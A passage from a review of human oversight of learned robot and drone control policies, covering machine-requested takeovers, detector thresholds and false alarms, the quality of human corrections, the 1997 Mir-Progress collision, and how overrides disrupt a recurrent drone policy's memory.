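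An explanation can delay a takeover if it makes a bad command sound reasonable. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) reports two experiments with human participants and warns that explanations may lead people to comply too readily. A study that measures only whether people trust the system more would count this as a success. Boyer, Robinson and colleagues (2026) use more useful measures in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Explanation Types in a Spaceflight-Relevant Human-Autonomy Teaming Task*, comparing types of explanation in a moving simulator task by performance, workload and situation awareness as well as trust and preference.

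Studies of overrides should also measure the time from the policy's first visible error to the supervisor's first command, with and without the display, in flights where the policy fails. The same test should include flights in which nothing goes wrong, because a display that makes supervisors too quick to intervene would also shorten that time.

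## Should the machine ask for the takeover?

People are bad at watching for rare failures, so a machine could watch instead and call the supervisor when something seems wrong. Researchers call this design robot-gated. In a human-gated design, the person decides when to step in. The X-62A combines the two, with a safety pilot and safety trips. But the trips measure the aircraft's motion, and a policy can go wrong well before the motion looks dangerous. Researchers have therefore built detectors that check the policy itself for problems, though they have mostly tested them on robot arms and simulated cars.

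### What a machine can measure

An early approach was to train a second network to predict the first one's mistakes. Zhang and Cho (2016) tested this method, which they called SafeDAgger, on a simulated racing car in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. One network steered from the camera image. The other used the same image to predict whether that steering would differ from an expert's by more than a set amount, and the expert drove whenever it predicted that it would. Recognising a difficult situation may be easier than handling it, since the second network might only have to tell a crowded road from an empty one. The expert was a program with access to the simulator's internal data, so the experiment tested the requests for takeover but not how a person would respond to them.

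Flying half a metre off the expert's path is fine in open air but may mean a crash beside a wall, so one fixed limit on the difference from the expert is too strict in some places and too lax in others. *EnsembleDAgger* (Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2018) added a second signal, the disagreement among ten networks trained on the same demonstrations. The networks give similar commands in situations that the demonstrations cover, but nothing in the training makes them agree elsewhere.

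Suppose three such networks command a drone to move left at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 metres per second. The standard deviation is 0.08. In an unfamiliar situation, they might command 2, 0.5 and −1 (a metre per second to the right), which raises the standard deviation to 1.2. The policy flies only if the standard deviation is below a threshold and the average command is close enough to the expert's.

To check the second condition, the expert has to supply commands while the policy is flying. *CubeDAgger* (2025) points out that this removes the delay of deciding to take over. But Zhang and Cho note that people can't drive well when the vehicle isn't responding to them, and that constantly supplying commands exhausts them.

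Menda and colleagues assume that experts avoid danger, so dangerous situations are also unfamiliar. This assumption doesn't hold for landing. Every demonstrated landing ends close to the deck, so the networks may agree very well there, even though that is where a small error does the most damage.

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) call such places bottlenecks in *ThriftyDAgger* and add an estimate of success to deal with them. A network learns from past runs how likely the policy is to reach its goal from each situation, and the system calls the supervisor when the estimate is low or when the policy networks disagree. The estimate gives less weight to later successes. With a discount of 1% per step, a certain success 50 steps away scores only 0.61, so a low score can mean that the goal is far away or that something is wrong.

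Distance from the training data can also signal that the machine should ask for a takeover. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) introduces a detector called FLOAT that compares the whole run so far with each recorded demonstration. The policy's image encoder turns each camera image into a list of numbers. FLOAT uses these numbers to find the closest match between the run's images and those of each demonstration. Its warning signal is the distance to the nearest demonstration. One odd image has little effect because FLOAT uses the whole run.

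### Where to set the threshold

Each of these signals is a number, so someone has to choose the value at which the system asks for a takeover. If a higher number means more trouble, a lower threshold catches more failures but also interrupts more runs that would have gone well.

When failures are rare, even a good detector makes mostly false calls. Suppose a policy fails in 10 of 1,000 episodes, and the detector catches 90% of the failures and falsely flags 5% of the other episodes. That gives 9 true calls and about 50 false ones, so only 15% of the calls are genuine. The middle row below is this example, and the other two show what different thresholds might do (all the numbers are invented):

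| Threshold | Failures caught | Good episodes flagged | True calls | False calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100% | 20% | 10 | 198 |
| Medium | 90% | 5% | 9 | 50 |
| High | 60% | 1% | 6 | 10 |

Lowering the threshold from medium to low catches one more failure and adds about 148 false calls. That is worthwhile if a crash is worse than 148 interruptions, which is surely true for a crewed aircraft but may not be for a cheap drone.

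The interruptions can also cause crashes. If every call forces a takeover, and the supervisor crashes in one in five needless takeovers (the figure in the first section's invented example), the 50 false calls cause 10 crashes, more than the 9 failures the detector caught. A call that only alerts the supervisor, who can look and leave the policy flying, would avoid most of these crashes but use some of the time available for a rescue.

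As the policy improves, a larger share of the detector's calls for takeover are false. When the policy fails in 100 of 1,000 episodes, the detector makes 90 true calls and 45 false ones. When the policy fails in only one of 1,000, fewer than 2% of the same detector's calls are true, and a supervisor might reasonably start to ignore them.

The false-call rate also depends on how often the detector checks. At ten checks a second, a 30-second landing has 300 checks. If errors at different checks were independent, flagging no more than 5% of good landings would require a false-alarm rate of at most about 0.02% per check. In practice errors cluster, which lowers the share of good landings flagged, but that share can still be much higher than the error rate per check. In one of Yu and colleagues' tasks, FLOAT correctly gave no alarm at 99.3% of steps but flagged 9% of the successful runs.

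Hoque and colleagues instead set thresholds from a target call rate. The supervisor chooses how often to be called, for example at 1% of time steps, and the system sets each threshold at the value that only 1% of earlier situations exceeded. This is convenient, but the target reflects how busy the supervisor is, not how often the policy fails. A policy that never fails would still produce calls, and if a policy got much worse, recalculating the threshold would bring the number of calls back down to the target.

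### What recent systems achieve

ARMADA uses FLOAT to share human operators among several robot arms. Yu and colleagues compared FLOAT on two tasks with detectors that judge each moment separately, one by its distance to the 50 nearest images in the demonstrations and the other by an estimate of uncertainty. The last column applies each detector's rates to 1,000 runs with 10 failures:

| Task and detector | Failures caught | Good runs flagged | True and false calls |
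|---|---|---|---|
| Hanging a mug, FLOAT | 78% | 18% | 8 and 174 |
| Hanging a mug, nearest images | 71% | 68% | 7 and 673 |
| Hanging a mug, uncertainty | 36% | 8% | 4 and 84 |
| Pouring marbles, FLOAT | 98% | 9% | 10 and 87 |
| Pouring marbles, nearest images | 87% | 57% | 9 and 566 |
| Pouring marbles, uncertainty | 43% | 4% | 4 and 37 |

FLOAT is clearly the best of the three, but with failures this rare it would still make about nine false calls for every true one on the marble task. Yu and colleagues report an average accuracy of nearly 95% over four tasks, but this measure gives failed and successful runs equal weight, so it doesn't reflect how many calls would be false when failures are rare. The 95% figure is also hard to reconcile with the table, because accuracy on the mug task was 80%, and even perfect scores on the two tasks not shown would bring the average to only 93.7%.

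The detection rates also don't account for timing, because a warning at any point in a failed run counts as a detection. FLOAT reacts only once the run has moved away from the demonstrations. Yu and colleagues show one case in which it missed an early failure and gave the alarm late, and another in which it gave a false alarm because the robot took unusually long to grasp a mug. A late alarm is still useful when a robot has dropped a mug, but a drone half a second from an obstacle needs the alarm immediately.

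Over three rounds of operation, with retraining in between, ARMADA's human intervention rate fell by 23.3 percentage points. With Sirius, an earlier system that needs a person to watch full-time, the rate fell by 8.8 points. The paper doesn't specify whether the rate is a share of time or of episodes. These results don't show that ARMADA's detector caused the whole difference.

ARMADA's rate started higher because the system moves the robot back to an earlier position while a person restores the scene, so the rate had further to fall. Its policy also improved more between rounds, which reduces the need for help whether a person or the machine initiates it.

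In *Policy Optimization Under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, Xue, An and Yan use human feedback to train the gate, which decides when to ask the person to take over. After each request, the person judges whether it was justified, steers for a few steps, and then judges whether that stretch went better than the previous one. From these answers, the gate learns to estimate the long-term value of asking and of not asking, and it chooses the option with the higher estimate.

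In a driving simulator with added control delays, students helped a car while it was learning. With a trained gate that decided when to ask for help, they had to watch or steer for 39.5% of the steps. That rose to 86.5% with a gate based on disagreement among networks, and to 100% with two human-gated methods, in which the person decides when to take over. The car had 51 safety violations with the trained gate, 55 with the disagreement gate, and 63 and 64 with the human-gated methods. The difference between the two gates is small given only three runs per method.

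The students also rated the concentration required by the trained gate at only 1.6 out of 5, against 4.5 and 4.7 for the human-gated methods. Xue and colleagues suggest that people felt less stress partly because they weren't directly responsible for safety violations. On a real aircraft, someone would still be responsible, and would know less about what the policy had been doing. People also judge only the takeover requests that the gate makes, not the moments when it should have made one and didn't, so the training corrects unnecessary requests more directly than missed failures.

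Control can also pass from the learned policy to other software. In *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a learned scheduler chooses among the policy, a controller that steers a robot arm back towards a demonstrated path, and a scripted plan for the task. The scheduler can't hand control to the human, but the human can take over at any time as an outer safety layer.

Across five tasks on one real robot arm, people controlled 0.77% of the training steps. They controlled 54.03% with a method that relied on an operator for corrections, and 14.29% with the best of the more automated alternatives. After training, the robot succeeded in 269 of 300 episodes, compared with 251 for each of the two strongest alternatives.

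The other two controllers, and occasionally a person, were in control, rather than the policy, for 56% of the training steps. When Lin and colleagues removed the scripted plan, success fell to zero on both tasks they tested, so much of the saving in operators' time depends on work that engineers did beforehand. The 0.77% counts only the time people spent steering, but a human who serves as the outer safety layer must also keep watching.

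### One supervisor for several robots

Takeover requests from the machine can help most when one person is responsible for several robots and can't watch them all closely. Hoque and colleagues had ten people look after three simulated robot arms that were threading rings over a cylinder. In the human-gated condition, participants watched all three arms and chose when to step in, while in the others they played a card-matching game until a robot requested a takeover. LazyDAgger is a version of SafeDAgger that keeps the person in control for longer after each request.

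| Who decides | Rings threaded | Interventions | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 5.1 | 10.6 | No card game |
| SafeDAgger | 3.0 | 22.1 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 5.1 | 10.0 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.2 | 7.9 | 33.0 |

Having the machine ask for the takeover is better than having people watch continuously only if its detector is good enough. People using the best detector got nearly twice as much done as when they watched continuously, and also had time for the card game. The worst detector interrupted them so often that they got less done than by watching.

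The advantage in success disappeared with a single robot. Every trial succeeded, both in the 20 where a person watched throughout and in the 20 where ThriftyDAgger called the person in. Both of ThriftyDAgger's signals seemed to matter, since success fell to 18 of 20 without the estimate of success and to 12 of 20 without the disagreement signal, although the versions also differed in the policies they had trained.

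The main risk with several robots is that two need help at once. Suppose ten drones each make 20 landings an hour, and the detector from the 1,000-episode example monitors them all. It would call the supervisor about 12 times an hour. If each call takes a minute to handle, roughly 20% of calls arrive while the supervisor is busy with another. Without the false calls, there would be fewer than two calls an hour, and only about 3% would wait.

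These figures assume that the drones fail independently. A gust or a lost satellite signal could affect all ten at once, and nine would then have to wait for help, even if few had failed earlier that day.

ARMADA puts requests in a queue and assigns the oldest to the next free operator. This suits robot arms, which can usually stop and wait. A drone low over a heaving deck may need help within two seconds, while another that sent its request earlier could hover for ten minutes, so a queue for aircraft should be ordered by urgency. Yu and colleagues also treat a busier operator as a sign of efficiency, because the operator is producing more training data. For safety, though, it is useful to have an idle operator who can respond immediately.

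Making each intervention less work is another way to stretch one person's attention. In *AURA*, Ma, He and colleagues (2026) built a pavement robot whose operator decides when to step in but doesn't have to steer. The operator types an instruction, draws a rough path on the video or sets an arrow for speed and direction, and the policy controls the wheels. Ma and colleagues report over 44% fewer takeovers under similar conditions. The operator still has to notice the problem, and typing is too slow for a drone about to hit something.

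### When the network is confident and wrong

The main objection to letting the machine call for a takeover is that its network may be most confident where it is wrong. In an example from Xue and colleagues' driving simulator, the car was pointing in a dangerous direction, but the gate based on disagreement gave a low probability of calling. Xue and colleagues explain that a dangerous place stops looking unfamiliar once the car has been there a few times. A gate trained to imitate people's past interventions was likely to call at a safe moment, probably because people had been overcautious near hazards. The gate trained on feedback detected both dangerous moments in the example, but one example can't show how often it would fail elsewhere.

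Adding more networks doesn't solve this, because networks trained on the same demonstrations can share the same mistake. If every recorded landing took place on a dry deck, all ten networks might misread the reflections on a wet one in the same way. FLOAT has a similar weakness because it relies on the policy's own image encoder. Many of the failures that remained after ARMADA's retraining came from misjudging a mug's rotation or the gripper's depth. If the encoder makes a bad grasp look like a good one, FLOAT may not detect the failure until the mug falls.

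The usual answer is to let the human override at any time and have the machine request takeovers as well. Suppose a supervisor working without a detector notices 80% of failures, and a detector catches 90%. If the supervisor also notices 80% of the failures the detector misses, together they catch 98%. If the supervisor comes to rely on the detector and notices only 20% of the failures it misses, they catch 92%, still more than either alone. But if the detector catches only 60% and the supervisor relies on it just as much, they catch 68%, less than the 80% the supervisor would catch without it.

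So any system with a detector is worth equipping with an override that people can use at any time, but adding a detector can make things worse when the supervisor is already attentive. The outcome depends on how closely people keep watching once they expect to be called. Hoque and colleagues couldn't measure this in their study, because they told participants to play cards until a robot called.

*SAFe-Copilot* (Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for cars that lets the driver intervene at any time and also requests help when the policy's candidate paths differ too much from one another or change too much between camera frames. In both cases, a vision-language model chooses the driver's plan, the policy's plan or a mixture of the two, so the driver's override isn't final.

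In simulations by Nguyen and colleagues, requests for help reduced the number of scenarios with collisions from 83 to 70 out of 180. The detector found 90% of the moments when the policy was uncertain, but the researchers don't report what share of impending collisions it caught or how often it raised false alarms. They tested free intervention separately, using a simulated driver that sometimes made mistakes. Neither test had a person at the controls, so it remains unknown whether people who expect a request would still step in without one.

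## Are human corrections better than the policy's own actions?

Even a timely takeover can make matters worse if the human steers less well than the policy would have. To measure this, researchers have to compare the human's correction with what the policy would have done from the same moment. Two 2026 studies did so in simulation, one with a robot exploring tunnels and one with robot arms. In both, human corrections tended to help, but some did harm.

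### Experienced and inexperienced supervisors

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, had 27 people supervise a tracked robot as it mapped four tunnels. The robot ran software from a robotics competition, which the paper doesn't describe as a learned policy. Everyone watched the same recording of each tunnel until they chose to intervene, which they could do once per tunnel by placing a waypoint on the map for the robot to drive to. The researchers later ran the simulation forward from each waypoint and compared the area the robot covered with the area it covered when nobody intervened.

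The robot covered significantly more ground with help from the five experienced operators or the 11 intermediates than it did alone. Help from the 11 novices did not significantly increase its coverage (p = 0.13), and some of their waypoints reduced it. In the first tunnel, for example, novices and intermediates sent the robot into a narrow passage, while the experienced operators directed it away from the place where it got stuck.

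In the third tunnel, the robot did better without people. It had no serious trouble until near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a shorter new one. Only a few participants noticed and corrected that mistake.

Novices intervened earliest, reacting to obvious signs such as the robot stopping near a wall, whereas experienced people gave it time to free itself. Waiting is reasonable with a tunnel robot, because a stuck robot usually stays where it is. But a drone on a bad descent keeps getting closer to the deck, so a pilot who waits as long might lose the aircraft.

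Confidence was a poor guide to skill. On a scale from 1 to 10, novices rated their confidence in their interventions at 7.0, experts at 6.8 and intermediates at 4.2, though only 19 of the 27 gave a rating. A supervisor's confidence is therefore a bad basis for deciding who can override the policy.

The p-values overstate the strength of the evidence. The number of independent observations in the tests implies that the researchers had only one run of the robot alone in each tunnel, so they couldn't tell a typical run from a lucky one. They also apparently treated each person's four interventions as if they came from four different people. The overall difference between the groups was only moderately significant (p = 0.036), which is hard to reconcile with the p-values below 0.001 reported for some pairs of groups.

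Area covered is also a narrow measure of "better" because it leaves out damage to the robot. Every tunnel contained a planned failure and participants expected to intervene, so the study can't show how often supervisors would interrupt a robot that needed no help. Jiang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison across 16 real search-and-rescue missions, in which even expert operators sometimes intervened needlessly or made things worse.

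### Comparing single actions

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, compared the human's actions with the robot's. Eight people who knew how to steer robot arms supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it was still learning, over about 2,000 attempts. For each task, the researchers trained an expert policy and a network that estimates an action's value, which is higher the sooner the arm would finish if the expert policy took over right after that action. The human's action had a higher value than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant.

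At the bottom of that range, the corrections were only slightly better than chance. In 30.1% of takeovers, the arm was further from finishing the task when the takeover ended than when it began. People also steered worse when correcting the robot than when demonstrating the task from the beginning, perhaps because a correction starts from a position that the person didn't choose.

The researchers estimated that the average correction left the arm 3.16 times as many steps from the goal as the expert's action would have, compared with 1.91 times for demonstrations. A typical correction can't have tripled the remaining work, because a step in the wrong direction adds only about two steps (itself and the one that undoes it), or 4% when the goal is 50 steps away. The high averages probably come from actions taken very near the goal, from mistakes the arm couldn't undo, such as dropping an object,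 or from errors in the value estimates.

The value measures only how soon the arm would finish, with no separate penalty for damage. It also assumes that an expert continues after the correction. The value can drop when a person pulls the gripper back to realign it, because an expert could have continued from where it was. Climbing away from a heaving deck for another try would lower the value in the same way, although it may be the right decision for that pilot.

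A low value can also reflect a different plan. If the expert policy grasps an object from the left and the human prefers the right, the human's actions may score badly even though they would work. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people and the finished policy chose different actions but succeeded at similar rates, about 70% to 80%. However, the people were correcting a robot that was still learning, and a finished policy would have been harder to outperform.

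People mostly took over when the arm had stopped making progress. Its individual actions at those moments were about as good as at other times, so there was often no single bad action to improve on, which may partly explain the near-even split. This habit is worrying for flight because a drone that descends too fast keeps making progress towards the deck until it crashes. A supervisor who waits for progress to stall would not step in before the crash.

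Human corrections may be worst at the start of a takeover. In *ROVE* (2026), operators took over a humanoid robot that copied their body movements. Even skilled operators hesitated, pulled a hand back or continued a failing movement before they got the task going again. The robot's policy paused while they matched their posture to the robot's, an advantage that a drone pilot wouldn't have.

*ROVE* found that a policy trained to imitate the corrections did worse on both tasks than one trained only on demonstrations. This suggests that the corrections contained a lot of bad steering. But the operators kept going until they finished the task, so a correction that starts badly can still end in success if the robot survives the first few seconds.

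### When oversight lowers the risk

The earlier formula for team success showed that the same person can improve a weak policy and spoil a strong one. A fuller version splits rescues into noticing and saving, and spoiled runs into needless takeovers and the harm they do. Let p now be the chance that the policy would fail by itself, not its chance of succeeding. Let d be the chance that the human notices the failure, and c the chance that the takeover then saves the situation. Let f be the chance that the human takes over needlessly when the policy would have done fine, and h the chance that a needless takeover causes a failure. Then:

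risk with oversight = p × (1 − d × c) + (1 − p) × f × h

The first part covers the failures that the human doesn't prevent, and the second covers those that the human causes. Suppose that d is 0.8, c is 0.7, f is 0.1 and h is 0.05 (all invented):

| Risk without oversight | Failures not prevented | Failures caused | Risk with oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.4% | 0.45% | 4.9% |
| 1% | 0.44% | 0.50% | 0.94% |
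| 0.1% | 0.04% | 0.50% | 0.54% |

The same supervisor halves the risk of the weak policy and makes the strong one more than five times as dangerous. The break-even point is where the failures prevented equal the failures caused:

p / (1 − p) = (f × h) / (d × c)

With these numbers, the supervisor breaks even when p is about 0.9%. Better rescues don't lower that threshold much, since even a supervisor who noticed every failure and saved every situation would break even at 0.5%. To improve the policy that fails 0.1% of the time, the original supervisor would have to cut needless takeovers from one in ten good flights to about one in 90. For a policy that rarely fails, training supervisors to avoid needless takeovers may therefore improve safety more than training them to fly better rescues.

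The human's habits are fixed in the formula, but a supervisor who comes to trust a good policy will probably watch it less closely and interrupt it less. If d drops to 0.4 and f to 0.01, the strong policy's risk with oversight is 0.12%. That is far below the 0.54% with the more attentive supervisor, but still slightly above the risk with no supervisor.

None of the flight experiments measured all four probabilities, so the break-even point for a real aircraft is unknown. The 51.8% to 69.9% range from *Q-OIL* is not an estimate of c, because it comes from comparing individual actions, while c concerns whether the whole takeover ends well.

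*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposes a similar calculation for deciding whether a human or a machine should detect failures. The calculation requires each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the probability of a failure, and the benefits and harms of right and wrong decisions.

Suppose a human misses 20% of failures and raises a false alarm in 10% of good flights, while an automatic monitor misses 40% and raises a false alarm in 1%. If the policy fails in 10% of flights, the human is the better choice when a missed failure is more than about four times as bad as a false alarm. If the policy fails in 0.1% of flights, the human is the better choice only when a missed failure is more than about 450 times as bad.

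Sheridan and Parasuraman assume that the costs and benefits are the same whether the human or the machine detects the failure. They may differ in a takeover, because a pilot who detects a failure late is less likely to fix it than a machine that detects it early. The break-even formula must therefore include c as well as d.

### What experiments outside robotics add

Experiments on AI-assisted decision-making show the same dependence on how good the machine is. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that each measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than the human alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

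That average hides a split. When the human was better than the AI, the combination beat the human by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding the human made the result 0.54 worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research group's experiments, in which an AI of the same accuracy helped people with two tasks:

| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
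|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong, while people who are bad at it overrule good advice and accept bad advice. A supervisor has to make a similar judgement, and one who can't land the drone in a crosswind may also be unable to tell a bad approach from a good one that looks odd. In the formula, that supervisor would have a low d and a high f as well as a low c.

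The direction of this result probably carries over to flight better than its size does. In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision, as a supervisor with an override does. But about 85% of the results came from tasks in which people chose from a fixed list of answers. Unlike a wrong answer about one hotel review, a clumsy takeover makes the next decision harder because it leaves the aircraft in a worse position.

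The participants also gave an answer in every case, whereas a supervisor usually does not intervene. This gives the supervisor fewer chances to disrupt a run that is going well, but more chances to miss a failure.

Only three of the experiments assigned some parts of the task to the human and others to the AI in advance. Those combinations did slightly better than the better of the two working alone, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend more research on dividing tasks this way. Having the human tap a drone's landing site on a map would be one example.

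### Docking by hand at Mir

Manual control can go badly wrong even when the person is skilled and has plenty of time. On 25 June 1997, Vasily Tsibliyev, commander of the Russian space station Mir, was steering an uncrewed Progress supply ship towards Mir by remote control when it struck the station and punctured the hull.

Progress ships normally docked automatically using Kurs, a Ukrainian radar system, but NASA's *Mir-Progress Collision* explains that Russia could no longer afford it. Mission control therefore had the crew test TORU, a manual system that had until then been a backup, so the crew wasn't taking over from a failing autopilot.

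*Collision in Space*, an analysis from a NASA human-factors laboratory, describes how the test went wrong. An earlier attempt had nearly ended in a collision after the video picture failed, possibly because of interference from the Kurs radar. This time the controllers switched the radar off, which left Tsibliyev without readings of distance or speed. He took control 6 kilometres from the station, whereas earlier crews had done so within 200 metres. The ship was already approaching at about 6.5 metres per second instead of the planned 5.

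Tsibliyev had to judge the Progress spacecraft's speed from how quickly Mir grew on a television screen. Michael Foale, the American astronaut aboard Mir, recalls in NASA's *Progress Collision* that the image "didn't change in size very fast". Tsibliyev realised the spacecraft was moving too fast when it was about 250 metres away, a minute before impact. He braked and steered it downwards, but it hit the station at about 3 metres per second.

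Simulations after the accident showed that many other manoeuvres would have avoided the collision, and so would leaving the controls alone. Tsibliyev's last correction was therefore worse than doing nothing, though he had no way to know that.

A better pilot might not have prevented the collision. Tsibliyev's colleagues considered him one of the best TORU operators, but he had last practised on the simulator four months earlier and had had two days of rest since then. When other cosmonauts tried a similar approach in simulators, some also missed the docking port or hit the station, although many of those tests made the ship harder to control than it had really been. Tsibliyev had about 16 minutes at the controls, but his main problem was a lack of information, which more time would not have supplied.

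The same manual system, TORU, has also saved a docking. In March 2026, one of the automatic docking antennas on another Progress ship failed to deploy after launch. According to NASA's *Progress Cargo Craft Docks to Station Resupplying Crew* (2026), the cosmonaut Sergey Kud-Sverchkov used TORU to dock the ship with the International Space Station by hand. Neither ship had a learned policy, but a human supervising one during docking would also depend on speed readings and recent practice. A design that gives the policy radar but the human only video would repeat the mistake of 1997.

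### When a few corrections matter most

An override can be worth having even if most corrections are poor, because some failures do much more harm than others. Suppose that 60 of 100 corrections each waste ten seconds, 39 each save ten seconds, and one stops a drone from flying into a crowd. The human's action was better only 40% of the time, but few people would want to remove this supervisor. Vaccaro and colleagues make a similar point about medical diagnoses and bail decisions, where it may be worth including humans who are less accurate on average if they reduce the number of rare but very harmful errors.

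The break-even formula can account for differences in how bad the failures are. For the strong policy, which fails 0.1% of the time, the supervisor prevents a failure in 0.056% of flights and causes one in 0.5%. Oversight is still worthwhile if the failures it prevents are more than about nine times as bad as the failures it causes. That is plausible if a needless takeover usually ends in a missed landing and the policy's own failures end in crashes, but not if both end with the drone hitting the deck.

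The human also has to be good at handling rare failures in particular, and there is reason to doubt this, because supervisors get the least practice with them. If d and c were both 0.3 for such failures, the failures prevented would have to be about 56 times as harmful as those caused. Ordinary experiments can hardly settle whether supervisors are good enough, because they may include no such failures. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10,000 attempts, a study with 2,000 attempts, like that of Teegavarapu and colleagues, has an 82% chance of containing none.

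Designers can make oversight safer by making needless takeovers less harmful. A supervisor whose override only makes the drone climb away and hover has fewer ways to cause a crash than one who must fly it by hand. If this cut h from 0.05 to 0.005, the strong policy's risk with oversight would be 0.094%, just below the 0.1% without it. The drone would need a controller that can still climb and hover when the policy has failed.

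## What happens when the human hands control back?

Climbing away to hover only postpones the landing. The supervisor eventually hands control back, and the drone can still crash ten seconds after a perfect takeover because the policy has to fly on from wherever the supervisor left it.

Part of the trouble is that the pilot may hand back the drone in a state that was rare in training. Near the deck, a landing policy trains mostly in positions that its own approaches lead to, but a pilot who has just dodged a gust may leave the drone beside the platform and drifting backwards.

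A network's memory can make this worse. Some networks carry a summary of the flight so far from step to step, and during a takeover they keep updating it with readings from manoeuvres they did not command. The landing network from the first section has almost no memory, so two steps after the handback none of its inputs date from the human's flying.

### A drone that flies partly from memory

Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), at Cranfield University, measured this effect in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*. In their simulation, a drone crosses a 20-metre square at 1.5 metres per second while ten other aircraft wander at 0.5 metres per second. The policy controls only how sharply the drone turns, which it sets ten times a second. A flight succeeds if the drone gets within half a metre of its destination, and fails if it hits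 another aircraft or runs out of time.

The policy receives the positions of at most three aircraft within 8 metres, often a few tenths of a second late, and sometimes receives none. It receives the direction of the destination for half a second, then goes without it for four seconds, during which the drone flies 6 metres. A network without memory succeeded in only about 10% of flights with three other aircraft. The network with memory succeeded in more than 75% of flights at that stage and at every later one, up to ten aircraft.

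This memory is a long short-term memory (LSTM), a set of numbers that the network revises at every step. Learned gates control how much old content the memory keeps and how much new content it adds. To find out what information the numbers held, the team fitted weighted sums of them to estimate facts about the flight. The scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, were at least 0.80 for the drone's position, 0.72 for the distance to the nearest aircraft, and 0.69 for that distance three seconds later.

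### What an override does to the memory

The team then ran each flight twice, with the same start and the same random changes in traffic. The policy flew one run throughout, and in the other a script acting as the supervisor took over for one or two seconds.

Some scripts were helpful, such as a planner that had every aircraft's true position. One only turned away from the nearest aircraft, another flew straight ahead, as a drone might when its radio link fails, and a hostile one steered towards traffic. The team excluded pairs in which either drone crashed during the override or within 1.5 seconds of the handback, so that crashes it could not have prevented would not count against the policy.

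After an override, the weighted sums recovered less information from the policy's memory. The loss was largest for past events and the policy's own next command. It was smaller for the present, probably because new sensor readings help restore that information. Some of the missing information may still have been in the memory in a form that a weighted sum can't recover, though the team used two corrections to reduce this problem.

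Conrad and colleagues call a flight a "lost success" if it fails with the override but its twin succeeds without one. Lost successes made up 39% of the quarter of flights with the least memory damage and 54% of the quarter with the most. Memory damage was still linked to lost successes after the team adjusted for how far the override had moved the drone, the drone's heading error and its distance from the nearest aircraft.

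That is still a correlation, so the team also copied the memory from the interrupted flight into its undisturbed twin at the moment of handback, leaving the twin's position and sensor readings unchanged. Collisions rose by 4.6%, presumably percentage points, so a disturbed memory can cause crashes by itself. The size of the effect is hard to interpret, though, because the copied memory describes a path that the twin never flew, whereas in a real handback the memory and the position come from the same flight.

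The disturbance also tends to sustain itself. When the team fed both networks the same readings after the handback, the difference between their memories faded. It faded much more slowly in actual flights, because a different memory makes the drone turn differently. The drone then ends up somewhere else and gets different readings, which alter its memory again.

A single long override did more harm than several short ones. One continuous two-second override led to lost successes in 48% of pairs, two of one second each in 37%, and four of half a second each in about 30%. Even three one-second overrides, which lasted three seconds in total, led to lost successes in only 35%. These results favor brief corrections, but each extra correction adds two switches of control, and people often steer worst just after they take over.

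### Giving the network a record of the override

Erasing the policy's memory at handback, a seemingly obvious remedy, made collisions more frequent because it also erased information the policy still needed. A drone with a blank memory might fly for four seconds before it next received the direction of its destination. Freezing or hiding the sensor readings during the override didn't reliably help either.

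Two extra inputs did help. One is the command that the network proposed at the previous step, and the other is a flag that shows whether a supervisor's command replaced it. Conrad and colleagues built three networks that use these inputs differently. The "dual-feature" network processes flight data and override data separately, then stores both in one memory. The "dual-memory" network keeps a separate memory for each and combines them only when it selects a command. The "gated" network uses the override data to scale each piece of flight information up or down before it enters the memory.

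All the networks, including the ordinary one, trained with overrides in up to half their flights, so practice with overrides can't explain the difference between them:

| Test | Ordinary network | Redesigned networks |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides at fixed times, extra collisions | 15% | 4–6% |
| Overrides at fixed times, lost successes | 23% | 7–14% |
| Overrides likelier as traffic gets closer, lost successes | 47% | 24–38% |
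| Overrides by a human operator, lost successes | 65% | 21–25% |

The best redesigned network cut collisions after fixed-time overrides by 74% and reduced lost successes by 69%. When there were no overrides, it flew at least as well as the ordinary network.

Fixed-time overrides happened whether or not the drone needed help, so they resemble needless takeovers. The previous section's example set h, the chance that a needless takeover causes a failure, at 0.05. Here, counting flights that ran out of time as failures, h was at least 0.23 with the ordinary network and about 0.07 with the best one. A supervisor who needlessly takes over in one good flight in ten would therefore spoil at least 2.3% of good flights with the ordinary network and about 0.7% with the best one.

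However, counting lost successes leaves out flights that would have failed without the override but succeeded with it. If a policy succeeds in 80% of flights, and an override only replaces the traffic ahead with new traffic of equal difficulty, then 16% of pairs of flights (0.8 × 0.2) are lost successes, but another 16% are gained successes, and the overall success rate stays at 80%. For a policy that succeeds in 95% of flights, each figure is about 5%. Some of the redesigned networks' advantage could therefore come from flying better in general.

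The best design also depends on the pattern of overrides. When an automatic monitor intervened every time another aircraft came too close, lost successes occurred in about 47% of pairs with the dual-memory network, only slightly less often than with the ordinary network. With the dual-feature network, they occurred in about 24%.

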